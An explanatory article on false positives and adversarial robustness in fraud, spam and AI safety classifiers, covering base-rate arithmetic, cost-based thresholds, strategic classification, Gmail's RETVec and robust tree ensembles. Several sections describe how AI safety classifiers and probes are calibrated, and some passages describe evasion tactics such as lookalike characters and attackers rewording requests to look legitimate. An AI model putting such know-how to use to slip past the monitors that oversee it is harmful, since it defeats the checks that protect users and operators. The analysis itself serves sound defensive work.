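# Adversarial robustness and false positives in fraud, abuse and AI safety classifiers

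## Thresholds, base rates and false alarms

Banks, mail providers, social platforms and AI companies use classifiers, programs that flag card payments, emails, posts or chatbot requests that look like abuse. Classifiers handle more items than human staff could read, and their output often takes effect immediately, as when a bank declines a payment or a chatbot refuses to answer.

Fraud, abuse and AI safety classifiers let some abuse through and stop some people who were doing nothing wrong. Both mistakes are harder to reduce because fraudsters, spammers and people who want dangerous help from an AI model watch what gets blocked and change what they do. Operators then tighten their systems, and legitimate users may face refusals, extra checks and delays. How much this affects them depends partly on simple arithmetic about rare events, and the results regularly surprise even specialists.

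### From a score to an action

A classifier usually computes a score rather than a bare yes or no. A fraud model, for example, might combine the amount, the country, the device and the time since the last purchase into one number between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system acts on every item that scores above it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for Google's AI model. A small classifier takes as input the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a request, and if the score passes the threshold, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing the answer. Besides blocking, a bank can hold a payment for review or ask for a second password, and an AI company can pass the request to a weaker model.

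A false positive is a legitimate item that the classifier treats as abuse. A false negative is an abusive item that it lets through. "Positive" here means "looks like abuse", but usage varies. For example, *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) discusses account recovery, where the classifier is meant to identify the rightful owner, so a false positive is a hacker who gets in.

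Two rates describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of abusive items it catches. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the two rates against each other at every threshold gives the classifier's trade-off curve, which engineers call the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

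*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a paper on software that watches computer systems for break-ins, describes the curve that plots a detector's detection rate against its false alarm rate. The curve starts where the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero, and ends where it flags everything and both are 100%. Flagging at random gives a straight diagonal between these two points, so any useful detector lies above it. An operator can also reach any point on the line between two settings by switching between them at random, so a new detector is an improvement only if it lies above that line.

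Each further cut in the false positive or false negative rate raises the other rate by more. In an example with invented numbers, Bursztein shows that cutting one rate from 0.3% to 0.2% might raise the other from 0.3% to 0.42%, while a further cut to 0.1% might raise it to 2%. The second cut is the same size as the first but raises the other rate by about thirteen times as much. For Gmail, Google chose to protect good mail. Bursztein gives a false positive rate of 0.05%, in exchange for which users accept a false negative rate of 0.1%.

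Moving a classifier's threshold trades missed abuse against false positives. Better data or a better model can raise the detection rate without raising the false positive rate. So a claim that a system now catches more abuse needs to include the false positive rate before and after the change, because lowering the threshold alone would also catch more abuse.

### Why most alarms are false

If a payment firm handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, a classifier that catches 90% of the fraud and flags 1% of the honest payments will flag 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones. About 92% of its flags will be false alarms.

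| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged payments are fraudulent, so precision, the share of flagged items that are abusive, is about 8%.

The cause is the base rate, meaning the share of all traffic that is abusive. Here it is 0.1%, so there are 999 honest payments for each fraudulent one, and 1% of a huge group outnumbers 90% of a tiny one. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*:

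precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Catching all 1,000 frauds would raise precision only to 9%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the firm would have to flag no more than about one honest payment in 10,000. Overall accuracy is a useless guide here because the classifier judges 99.0% of payments correctly, while a program that approved every payment would judge 99.9% correctly and catch no fraud.

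Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection, starting from a medical example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore the base rate, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each touching about ten records, which gives a base rate of two in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress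 false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

The figures for the installation were assumptions, but the conclusion depends little on them because any sufficiently rare event leads to the same result. Axelsson had weaker evidence for another claim, that most human operators would stop trusting a device once half its alarms were false. He based this expectation on studies of power stations, mills and ships because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Where a system blocks items automatically, there may be no operator, and false alarms affect customers directly.

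A test can also overstate a classifier's precision if the base rate is higher in the test than in real use. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) evaluates a model that detects design flaws in automated software workflows. The model catches 72.5% of the flaws and has a false positive rate of 9.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of flawed and sound items, 88% of its alarms were correct. If only 10% of items had flaws, the same two rates would mean that about 46% of its alarms were correct.

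The two rates can also change from one dataset to another. In a second dataset, where 31.5% of items had flaws, the formula predicted a precision of 77.9%, but the actual figure was 71.7% because the false positive rate had risen to 14.9%. To know the precision on live traffic, an operator has to measure it there.

### What the threshold should be

Low precision is not in itself a reason to leave an item alone. It may be worth stopping several honest payments to prevent one very expensive fraud. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that an item is abusive, where "calibrated" means that of all the items given a probability of 20%, about 20% really are abusive. Let *L* be the loss from letting an abusive item through and *c* the cost of stopping a legitimate one. Letting the item pass has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*. The operator should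 therefore block when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*L* + *c*).

If a missed fraud costs *L* = 100 and blocking an honest payment costs *c* = 10, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. A payment with a 5% chance of fraud should pass, since letting it through costs 5 on average and blocking it costs 9.50. At 20%, letting it through costs 20 and blocking it costs 8, so the firm should block it, even though the payment is four times as likely to be honest as fraudulent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 50% when they are equal and about 1% when a miss costs a hundred times as much as a false positive.

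*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule and a card-payment example in which the costs depend on the amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, since it may prevent further fraud, while refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 purchase only when the chance of fraud exceeds 40%, but a $1,000 purchase when it exceeds just under 4%, so a single threshold would be wrong for most payments. The method is now routine enough that the documentation of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, includes a worked fraud example with costs that vary by transaction.

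Where a miss could be catastrophic, *L* is much larger than *c*, so the threshold falls towards zero. The AI company Anthropic took this approach with one of its models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it deliberately set classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless.

For the payment firm, again with *L* = 100 and *c* = 10, blocking every flagged payment saves 900 × 100 = 90,000 and costs 9,990 × 10 = 99,900, so the firm would do better with no classifier. If a higher threshold catches 70% of the fraud and flags 0.2% of honest payments, the saving is 70,000 and the cost is 19,980, a gain of about 50,000. Going from the higher threshold to the lower one catches 200 more frauds but stops 7,992 more honest payments, so only 2.4% of the additional alarms are real. The cost rule applies to the payments just above the threshold, because precision is an average over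 all flagged payments and can look acceptable even when blocking those payments loses money.

The rule also needs a real probability, and a score between 0 and 1 may not be one, often because developers trained the classifier on data with far more abuse than live traffic contains. Elkan proves how to correct for this. The correction multiplies the item's odds of fraud (the chance of fraud divided by the chance of no fraud) by the odds in live traffic, then divides by the odds in the training data. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments gives a payment a 90% probability of fraud. In traffic where one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the corrected probability is about 0.9%, well under the 9% threshold. Only a score above 0.99 would justify a block. The correction assumes that fraud looks the same as it did in training, which stops being true once adversaries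 adapt.

Some AI developers set thresholds without estimating probabilities. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Because the weights apply to rates and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, a single miss can count for more than a single false alarm despite its lower weight. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a miss would count about 100 times as much as a false alarm on ordinary traffic.

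Another approach is to limit how often a classifier may interrupt conversations and measure how much abuse it catches within that limit. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated several of Anthropic's classifiers to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's own traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Both figures include any real abuse that the systems caught.

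### Per item, per session, per user

A false positive rate of 0.05% is negligible for one exchange with a chatbot, but a classifier may check thousands of exchanges from a heavy user. If each legitimate item has a chance *f* of a false positive, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in *n* legitimate items is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Chance of a false positive per item | At least one in 10 items | In 100 items | In 1,000 items |
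|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.38% | 3.7% | 32% | 98% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Someone who sends 20 requests every working day reaches 1,000 in ten weeks. At a false positive rate of 0.05% per request, about two in five such users would be wrongly flagged at least once in that time, and at 0.38% nearly all would. The problem is worse for AI agents, which make many model calls during one task. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) set an alarm to flag 5% of harmless calls and found that halting on any alarm would stop most harmless runs.

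Published trigger rates are hard to compare when they use different units or come from different traffic. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If a session held 30 exchanges and the triggers were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.17% of exchanges. That is a little over three times a rate of 0.05% of exchanges, rather than a hundred times. The mix of traffic also affects the rate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model hand over to a weaker one on roughly 8% of the tasks in its own set of tests.

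Base rates also depend on whether a detector classifies messages or users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that classifies users therefore looks for something seven times as common, but a week of messages also gives it more chances to misjudge each user. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem and left it open, simply treating ten log records as one event.

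The table's weakest assumption is that false positives are independent, because they cluster among certain users. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each and the classifier wrongly flags 50 of them, or 0.05%. If those errors were spread at random, they would reach about 49 people, nearly all of them once. If they all fell on ten users whose work resembles abuse, each of the ten would have five requests wrongly flagged and the other 990 would have none. The average is the same in both cases. Fable 5 came close to the second pattern at its launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company released the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist could expect to lose access to it on nearly every work question, even though blocking affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

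## What hardening against an adaptive adversary means

An adaptive adversary is an abuser who observes what a classifier blocks and changes behaviour to avoid being blocked. A card thief whose $900 purchase is blocked may try $90, and a spammer may reword a message until it reaches the inbox. Hardening is any change intended to keep detection high after abusers adapt. Its effect on false positives depends on what the operator changes and on how closely abusers can imitate legitimate users.

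### Adaptation and ordinary drift

Data also changes when nobody is trying to evade the classifier. Shoppers spend more in December, and new phones and shops appear. Engineers call this drift. It can make a classifier less accurate, but it would happen whatever the classifier did, whereas adaptation is a response to the classifier. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that methods for handling drift account for changes over time but not for changes that depend on the classifier.

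When data drifts for reasons unrelated to the classifier, retraining on recent data works until the data drifts again, but an adversary changes tactics in response to the retrained classifier. An adversary also looks for the change that helps most, so a classifier that handles random changes to its inputs well may still fail against a few chosen ones.

Both problems reduce detection, so an operator may not know which one it has. Abuse that gathers just below a threshold suggests adaptation. *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) describes how this might happen. A detector raises an alarm when a computer sends more than a certain number of emails a day, because malware may be using it to send spam. The attacker sends fewer emails until the alarms stop, but keeps sending some because otherwise the spam would earn nothing.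 The operator can lower the limit only so far before it flags too many ordinary computers. Eventually neither side gains by changing its behavior again, which game theorists call an equilibrium. If the error rate at that point is unacceptable, the operator needs other evidence, such as what the programs on the computer are doing.

### Ways to harden a classifier

The quickest response is to lower the threshold, which needs no new data or software but adds false positives.

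Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they alter known abuse as an abuser might and train the classifier to recognise the result. This works best when the alterations resemble those that real abusers make.

Another option is to rely on features that are hard or expensive to fake. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes. The number predicts success at school, but parents who knew the rule could fill an attic with unread books. In the paper's experiment on spam in online reviews, word counts and capital letters were treated as easy to change, while links and phone numbers were treated as costly to remove because a spammer loses business without them. An operator can sometimes make faking harder, too. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues mention a lender that checks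 whether applicants own their homes instead of taking their word for it.

Quick retraining shortens the time a trick works, but it doesn't make the next trick harder to find. It also needs a steady supply of correctly labelled examples. Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds between a filter and a spammer who could only add words, and found that the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that made a message look innocent stopped doing so once spam was full of them. The spammer then dropped those words, which made them look innocent again.

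Finally, an operator can add a second classifier and block whatever either one flags. Suppose evasion has cut the first classifier's detection rate to 37%, while the second catches 60% of abuse, and each flags 1% of legitimate items. If their errors are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.63 × 0.40, or about 75%, and flag about 2% of legitimate items. A second classifier that uses the same evidence as the first would help much less, because it would tend to miss the same abuse.

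The system can abstain on doubtful items and pass them to a person instead of blocking them. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that abstaining on a wider range of items reduces errors under attack but worsens performance on ordinary items. The result follows almost directly from their definitions, which count each abstention on an ordinary item as an error. If a reviewer can clear a legitimate payment in a minute, abstaining on it does much less harm than refusing it.

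### A worked example

Suppose the scores of legitimate items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and those of abusive items follow N(3,1). A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of legitimate items and catches 75% of abuse. Abusers then find a way to lower their scores by 1, to N(2,1). The false positive rate is still 1%, since neither the threshold nor the scores of legitimate items have changed, but detection falls to 37%.

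To catch 75% again by changing only the threshold, the operator has to lower it by 1 as well, to 1.33, which raises the false positive rate to about 9%. If abusers lower their scores by another 1 and the operator lowers the threshold to match, the rate rises to 37%, and after one more round it reaches 75%. By then abusive and legitimate items have the same distribution of scores, and the classifier does no better than flagging at random.

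Suppose that, after the first round, the operator finds a second measurement that abusers cannot fake. Within each group, it is independent of the first score and has a standard deviation of 1, and its average is *m* higher for abusive items. The best combined score weights each measurement by its gap between the two groups, which gives a combined gap of √(2² + *m*²) standard deviations. If *m* is 2.24, the combined gap is 3, as it was before the abusers adapted, and the operator again catches 75% of abuse while flagging 1% of legitimate items.

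| Evidence | Detection at a 1% false positive rate | False positive rate at 75% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Original score, before adaptation | 75% | 1% |
| Original score, after adaptation | 37% | 9.2% |
| With a new feature, *m* = 1 | 46% | 5.9% |
| With a new feature, *m* = 2 | 69% | 1.5% |
| With a new feature, *m* = 2.24 | 75% | 1% |

Each row corresponds to a different trade-off curve. The adaptation pushed the operator onto a worse curve, and lowering the threshold only moved the operator along that curve. The new feature improved the curve. Even a fairly weak feature, with *m* = 1, cuts false positives at 75% detection by more than a third.

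Lowering the threshold to restore 75% detection may not be worthwhile. For the payment firm with 1,000 frauds in a million payments, lowering it to 1.33 would catch about 380 more frauds but stop about 82,000 more honest payments. If a missed fraud costs 100 and a blocked honest payment costs 10, the firm would save about 38,000 and lose about 820,000. At those costs, the cheapest threshold rises from 3.04 to 3.30 after the abusers adapt, because a payment scoring 3.04 is now less likely to be fraudulent. False positives fall from 0.12% to 0.05%, and detection from 49% to 10%. If a missed fraud cost 1,000, the cheapest threshold would instead fall from 2.27 to 2.15.

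So an operator that minimises its costs may respond to evasion by blocking fewer people and accepting more abuse.

### Classification as a game

Dalvi and colleagues were among the first to treat the contest as a formal game in which both sides have costs. Their spam filter used naive Bayes, a common method that adds up the evidence from each word. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets a message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than the message is worth. For each innocent-looking message, the improved filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly that text, and adds up their probabilities. If the total is high enough, it blocks the message.

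In a test with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. The improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary one had blocked two. False positives could fall because a spammer who disguises everything rarely sends plain spam, so a message that looks like plain spam is more likely to be legitimate.

This result shows that a defender can sometimes regain detection without new features or more false positives, but the conditions favored the defender, who knew the spammer's costs and method. The spammer did not know that the filter had changed, whereas a real spammer would notice the blocked messages and try something else.

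Hardt and colleagues gave the adversary more information. In their game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant sees it and may change his features, at a cost, before Jury classifies him. Jury wants to classify people according to their original features. Contestant gets 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so he will bear a cost of up to 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

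The solution is simple if each set of features has a price, and moving from one to another costs the difference in price, or nothing if the new one is cheaper. Contestant can then move freely between sets with the same price, so Jury gains nothing by distinguishing between them. Jury may as well accept everyone whose features meet a minimum price, and set that minimum 2 higher than it would if nobody cheated. The people who can reach the raised bar are those who started above the intended one. Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule of this kind from examples.

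For costs in general, they showed that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP, something most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, is intractable unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out good solutions for a particular spam filter or fraud model, but no efficient general procedure can be relied on to find the best hardened classifier.

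### The burden on people who deserve to pass

A person trying to get past a classifier may be honest. If legitimate users in the worked example could also lower their scores by 1, a threshold of 1.33 would exactly restore the original results, with 1% of legitimate users and 75% of abusers blocked, because everyone with an original score of up to 2.33 could get through. But about 8% of legitimate users, those with original scores between 1.33 and 2.33, would have to do something extra to pass, and the false positive rate would not include that effort.

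*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that people who deserve to pass would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they actually incur it. If lowering a score by one point costs one unit, the burden in the worked example rises nearly thirteenfold, from about 0.003 to 0.043 per legitimate user.

Their main theorem concerns an institution, such as a lender, that wants to maximize correct decisions. If nobody games its rule, it should accept anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 50%. But when people can game it, some below that level can make themselves look good enough, so the lender does better with a higher bar. The most accurate bar is the highest one that someone with a true 50% chance would still find worth the effort to reach. Milli and colleagues proved that any rule more accurate than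 the original 50% bar also imposes a larger social burden. They showed that every rule in their model is equivalent to some bar on the chance of repayment, and that raising the bar never makes it easier for anyone to clear. A lender can choose a bar between the original and the most accurate one, trading accuracy against social burden.

The burden can also fall unevenly. If the same change takes one group twice as much effort as another, and the two are otherwise alike, the first group's burden is twice as large, and the gap grows as the bar rises. A gap also appears if deserving members of one group tend to have worse scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Under a simple assumption about the effort needed to raise a score, a higher bar widened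 the gap.

The theorem assumes that how hard a change is to make depends only on how deserving a person looks before and after it. An honest applicant and a fraudster with the same features therefore find it equally hard to get through. This assumption is reasonable for padding a credit history but fits identity checks badly, because the real cardholder may be able to confirm a payment in seconds while a thief cannot do it at all. In such cases an operator may be able to stop more abuse with little extra burden on honest people.

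### Theorems on robustness and accuracy

A separate line of research began with image recognition, where changes too small for people to see can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers compare a classifier's natural error (its error rate on ordinary inputs) with its robust error (its error rate when an adversary can change each input by up to a fixed amount).

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

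robust error = natural error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an adversary could push across its decision boundary because they lie so close to it. A line divided into narrow bands that alternate between two classes illustrates the conflict between accuracy and robustness. A classifier that follows every band makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an adversary can always push an input into the next band, so its robust error (its error rate under attack) is 100%. A classifier that assigns everything to one class is wrong half the time, and no attack can make it worse. If that class were "abuse", the more robust classifier would block every legitimate user.

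The example is deliberately extreme, and real data may leave wider gaps between the classes. For practical use, Zhang and colleagues developed TRADES, a form of adversarial training in which one parameter sets the weight of robustness relative to natural accuracy. Choosing that parameter is like choosing a threshold, except that it changes the whole shape of the decision boundary.

In *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) studied a classifier that uses a single measurement and a fixed number of boundary points. They proved that, under mild conditions, giving up some accuracy can make the classifier less sensitive to manipulation. In their numerical examples, the best achievable combinations of accuracy and robustness depended only on the statistics of the data, so tuning could not improve on them.

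Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found exactly when the conflict arises for two bell curves with equal spread. In the one-dimensional case, legitimate items centre on −*μ* and abusive ones on +*μ*, with a standard deviation of 1. A share *π* of all items is abusive, and the adversary can move any item by up to *ε*, which is less than *μ*. The two best thresholds are:

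- for ordinary data: ln((1 − *π*)/*π*) / (2*μ*)
- under attack: ln((1 − *π*)/*π*) / (2(*μ* − *ε*))

If half of all items are abusive, the logarithm is zero and so are both thresholds, so one classifier is best in both situations. With any other share, the thresholds differ and no classifier can minimise both kinds of error. More data, more computing power or a larger neural network would make no difference, because the theorem covers every possible classifier. The thresholds differ because attacks near the boundary cause more errors in the larger class. The best boundary under attack therefore moves away from the larger class and misclassifies more of the smaller one. The more unequal the classes are, the further it moves.

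When abuse is rare, as it usually is, the formula implies that robustness reduces false positives. Dobriban and colleagues used an example with *π* = 0.2, *μ* = 1 and *ε* = 0.5, for which the best threshold rises from 0.69 to 1.39. On ordinary data, the higher threshold cuts the false positive rate from about 4.5% to 0.9%, but it also cuts detection from 62% to 35%, which makes the robust classifier less accurate.

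The direction depends on the assumption that both errors are equally bad. Treating a miss as worse has the same effect in the formula as making abuse more common. In this example, if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is lower under attack, and the robust classifier flags more legitimate items. At a base rate of 0.1%, the ratio would have to exceed 999. An AI company that fears a catastrophic miss may well be in that position, but a shoe shop probably is not.

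The theorem also lets the adversary alter legitimate items, which fraudsters seldom have reason to do. In the worked example, where only abusers adapt, the optimal threshold can also rise or fall, but the change in direction happens at a different ratio.

### When more robustness means more false positives

More robustness means more false positives if the operator has no new evidence, already makes the best use of the evidence it has, faces abusers who can make themselves look more like legitimate users, and insists on catching as much abuse as before. In that case, the trade-off curve between catching abuse and avoiding false positives has got worse, and the operator can only move along it.

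Adding evidence may improve the curve, as it did in the worked example, but the evidence has to be hard to fake as well as informative today. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues recommend choosing features by how well they will work once the adversary has adapted, since a feature that works at first may not keep working. Features can also burden legitimate users. A check that only the real cardholder can complete keeps the false positive rate low, but it still takes the cardholder's time, and some honest people will fail it.

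If the existing model makes poor use of its evidence, a better one may both catch more abuse and flag fewer legitimate items. Dalvi and colleagues' filter used the same words as before and lost nothing, because it had learned what disguised spam looks like. These gains end once a classifier uses all the information in its features. After that, a more complex model can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Operators rarely know how close they are to that limit, so a failed attempt to improve the model is weak evidence that they have reached it.

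Imitation may also be too expensive. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues simulated an adversary whose profit from each abusive item fell as the disguise increased. The averages for legitimate and abusive items were four units apart, and an undisguised item that got through was worth 1. At a cost of 0.2 per unit of disguise, closing the whole gap would use up 80% of an item's value, and the adversary's expected profit was already close to zero. As the cost rose further, the adversary disguised items less, and the classifier's error rate returned almost to its original level of about 0.2%. A small increase in cost may achieve little, however, because the adversary stops only when the cost passes a certain level.

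Attackers who evade a classifier by imitating legitimate behaviour may do less harm as a result. A spammer who sends a genuine call for papers will get past the filter but sell nothing, and a card thief who makes only small purchases steals less. Losses can therefore fall even as the detection rate falls, so an operator that looks only at the detection rate could harden its classifier more than it needs to.

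At the other extreme, attackers can imitate legitimate items perfectly without giving anything up. Abusive and legitimate items then look identical, so any model that catches 75% of abuse also blocks 75% of legitimate items. Requests to a chatbot can come close to this, since someone planning an attack can type the same question as a student. To tell them apart, the operator needs information from outside the message, such as who is asking or what else they have asked.

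## Does hardening always raise false positives? Spam filters, fraud models and CAPTCHAs

Hardening does not always raise false positives. Google made Gmail's spam classifier harder to fool and reduced its false positives at the same time. But when researchers trained 19 robust versions of a Twitter spam detector, all of them flagged more innocent links than the ordinary version. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, now take up people's time while bots solve many of them easily.

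### Spam filters and altered letters

The people who built early spam filters worried more about losing good mail than about letting spam in. A user can delete spam in a second, but may never find out that a job offer went to the junk folder. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described a naive Bayes filter that removed a message only if its estimated probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%. That threshold suits someone who thinks losing a real message is 999 times as bad as seeing a spam message. Paul Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002), which made the method popular, described a filter that counted each appearance of a word in good mail twice, which made it more likely to let messages through.

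Google had the same priority with Gmail. In July 2015 it said that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average inbox and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. These figures match the error rates that Bursztein gave in 2018. However, the share of spam in the inbox equals the false negative rate only if people receive about as much spam as real mail. If nine in ten messages were spam, a filter that left 0.1% spam in the inbox would have missed only about 0.01% of all spam. In October 2023 Google said that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, a figure that covers only detection.

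Spammers often try to evade filters by replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, inserting invisible characters and padding messages with harmless keywords. Many classifiers start by looking up words or parts of words in a fixed vocabulary, so replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а" can turn a familiar word into an unknown one. The classifier then can't use that word as evidence of spam, even though it looks the same to a person.

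Google responded with RETVec, a new way for Gmail's spam classifier to turn text into numbers. RETVec encodes the characters of each word directly, in any language, and feeds them to a small neural network with about 200,000 parameters. Its developers trained the network on deliberately altered words using metric learning, a method for making a network give related inputs similar numbers. A misspelled or disguised word therefore gets numbers close to those of the original, so the classifier can apply what it has already learned about that word.

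After the switch to RETVec, the spam detection rate rose by 38%, the false positive rate fell by 19.4%, and the model used 83% less time on Google's AI chips. These are relative changes, and a detection rate can rise by 38% only if it starts at 72% or lower. Gmail as a whole stops nearly all spam, so the figure must describe one classifier or an especially difficult part of the spam. Lowering a threshold could not have reduced both missed spam and false positives. RETVec restored the model's ability to read evidence that was already in the messages. False positives may have fallen because honest people make typos too. RETVec probably helps less when spammers pad messages with harmless keywords, because those are real words.

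### Robust trees for Twitter spam

Spammers can also change the behaviour that a classifier measures. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, using 186,526 malicious and 236,146 harmless examples of links posted on Twitter, each described by 25 features. They used a tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree sorts links through a series of tests, such as whether a link redirects through servers on more than one continent.

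They first rated how much it would cost a spammer to raise or lower the value of each feature. Removing hashtags costs almost nothing, but spreading malicious pages over more servers is expensive because the spammer has to rent the servers from hosting firms that tolerate abuse.

Each time the training algorithm chose a question for a tree, it used these ratings to work out which links a spammer could feasibly move across the question's cut-off. It scored each question as if those links had ended up on whichever side did more damage, then picked the question with the best score. Questions about features that were easy to change became less likely to be chosen, because spammers could move so many links across the cut-off.

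The 19 robust models are based on different assumptions about how far a spammer could change each kind of feature. Within each of four groups (M1–M5, M6–M9, M10–M15 and M16–M19), the assumed changes get larger from one model to the next. The last column compares the average cost of evading each model with that of evading the ordinary one, for an attacker who knows exactly how the model works.

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Detection at a 1% false positive rate | Cost to evade (ordinary = 1) |
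|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 99.7% | 1 |
| M1 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 96.1% | 9.9 |
| M2 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 79.5% | 10.6 |
| M3 | 96.96% | 4.10% | 82.1% | 6.4 |
| M4 | 94.38% | 4.25% | 75.4% | 4.3 |
| M5 | 93.85% | 9.62% | 69.1% | 3.4 |
| M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 91.6% | 10.0 |
| M7 | 96.60% | 4.91% | 78.8% | 8.0 |
| M8 | 93.10% | 9.16% | 67.9% | 6.3 |
| M9 | 92.28% | 12.16% | 67.8% | 4.9 |
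| M10 | 98.51% | 1.84% | 97.2% | 5.8 |
| M11 | 97.31% | 3.65% | 86.7% | 2.9 |
| M12 | 96.86% | 4.07% | 74.8% | 5.4 |
| M13 | 94.54% | 5.91% | 77.5% | 8.3 |
| M14 | 96.36% | 4.95% | 74.7% | 4.8 |
| M15 | 93.81% | 6.57% | 67.3% | 5.3 |
| M16 | 97.31% | 3.48% | 86.2% | 3.5 |
| M17 | 97.41% | 2.70% | 90.6% | 6.1 |
| M18 | 93.41% | 9.08% | 70.8% | 6.4 |
| M19 | 96.48% | 4.75% | 73.0% | 6.4 |

Every robust model had at least twice the ordinary model's false positive rate. A different threshold would not have fixed this, since all of them detected less spam than the ordinary model when held to a 1% false positive rate. About 44% of the links in the data were malicious. If only 1% were malicious, about 53% of the ordinary model's flags would be correct, compared with about 27% of M6's.

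Models with more false positives were not reliably more robust. M5 had almost five times the false positive rate of M1 but cost about a third as much to evade. An operator who assumes a very powerful attacker can therefore end up with a model that is worse on both measures.

Chen and colleagues also tested an earlier training method that assumes all features are equally easy to change. Its best model had a false positive rate of 5.49%, about twice that of M6, which takes the attacker's costs into account. M6 also cost spammers 13% to 30% more to evade, depending on how the researchers weighted the features.

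These error rates come from spam that nobody had altered to evade the model. The ordinary model performs best on such data, but a spammer who understood it could evade it for as little as a tenth of the cost of evading the best robust models. An operator choosing between the models needs to know how much spam each would catch once spammers had adapted, and how many innocent links each would flag.

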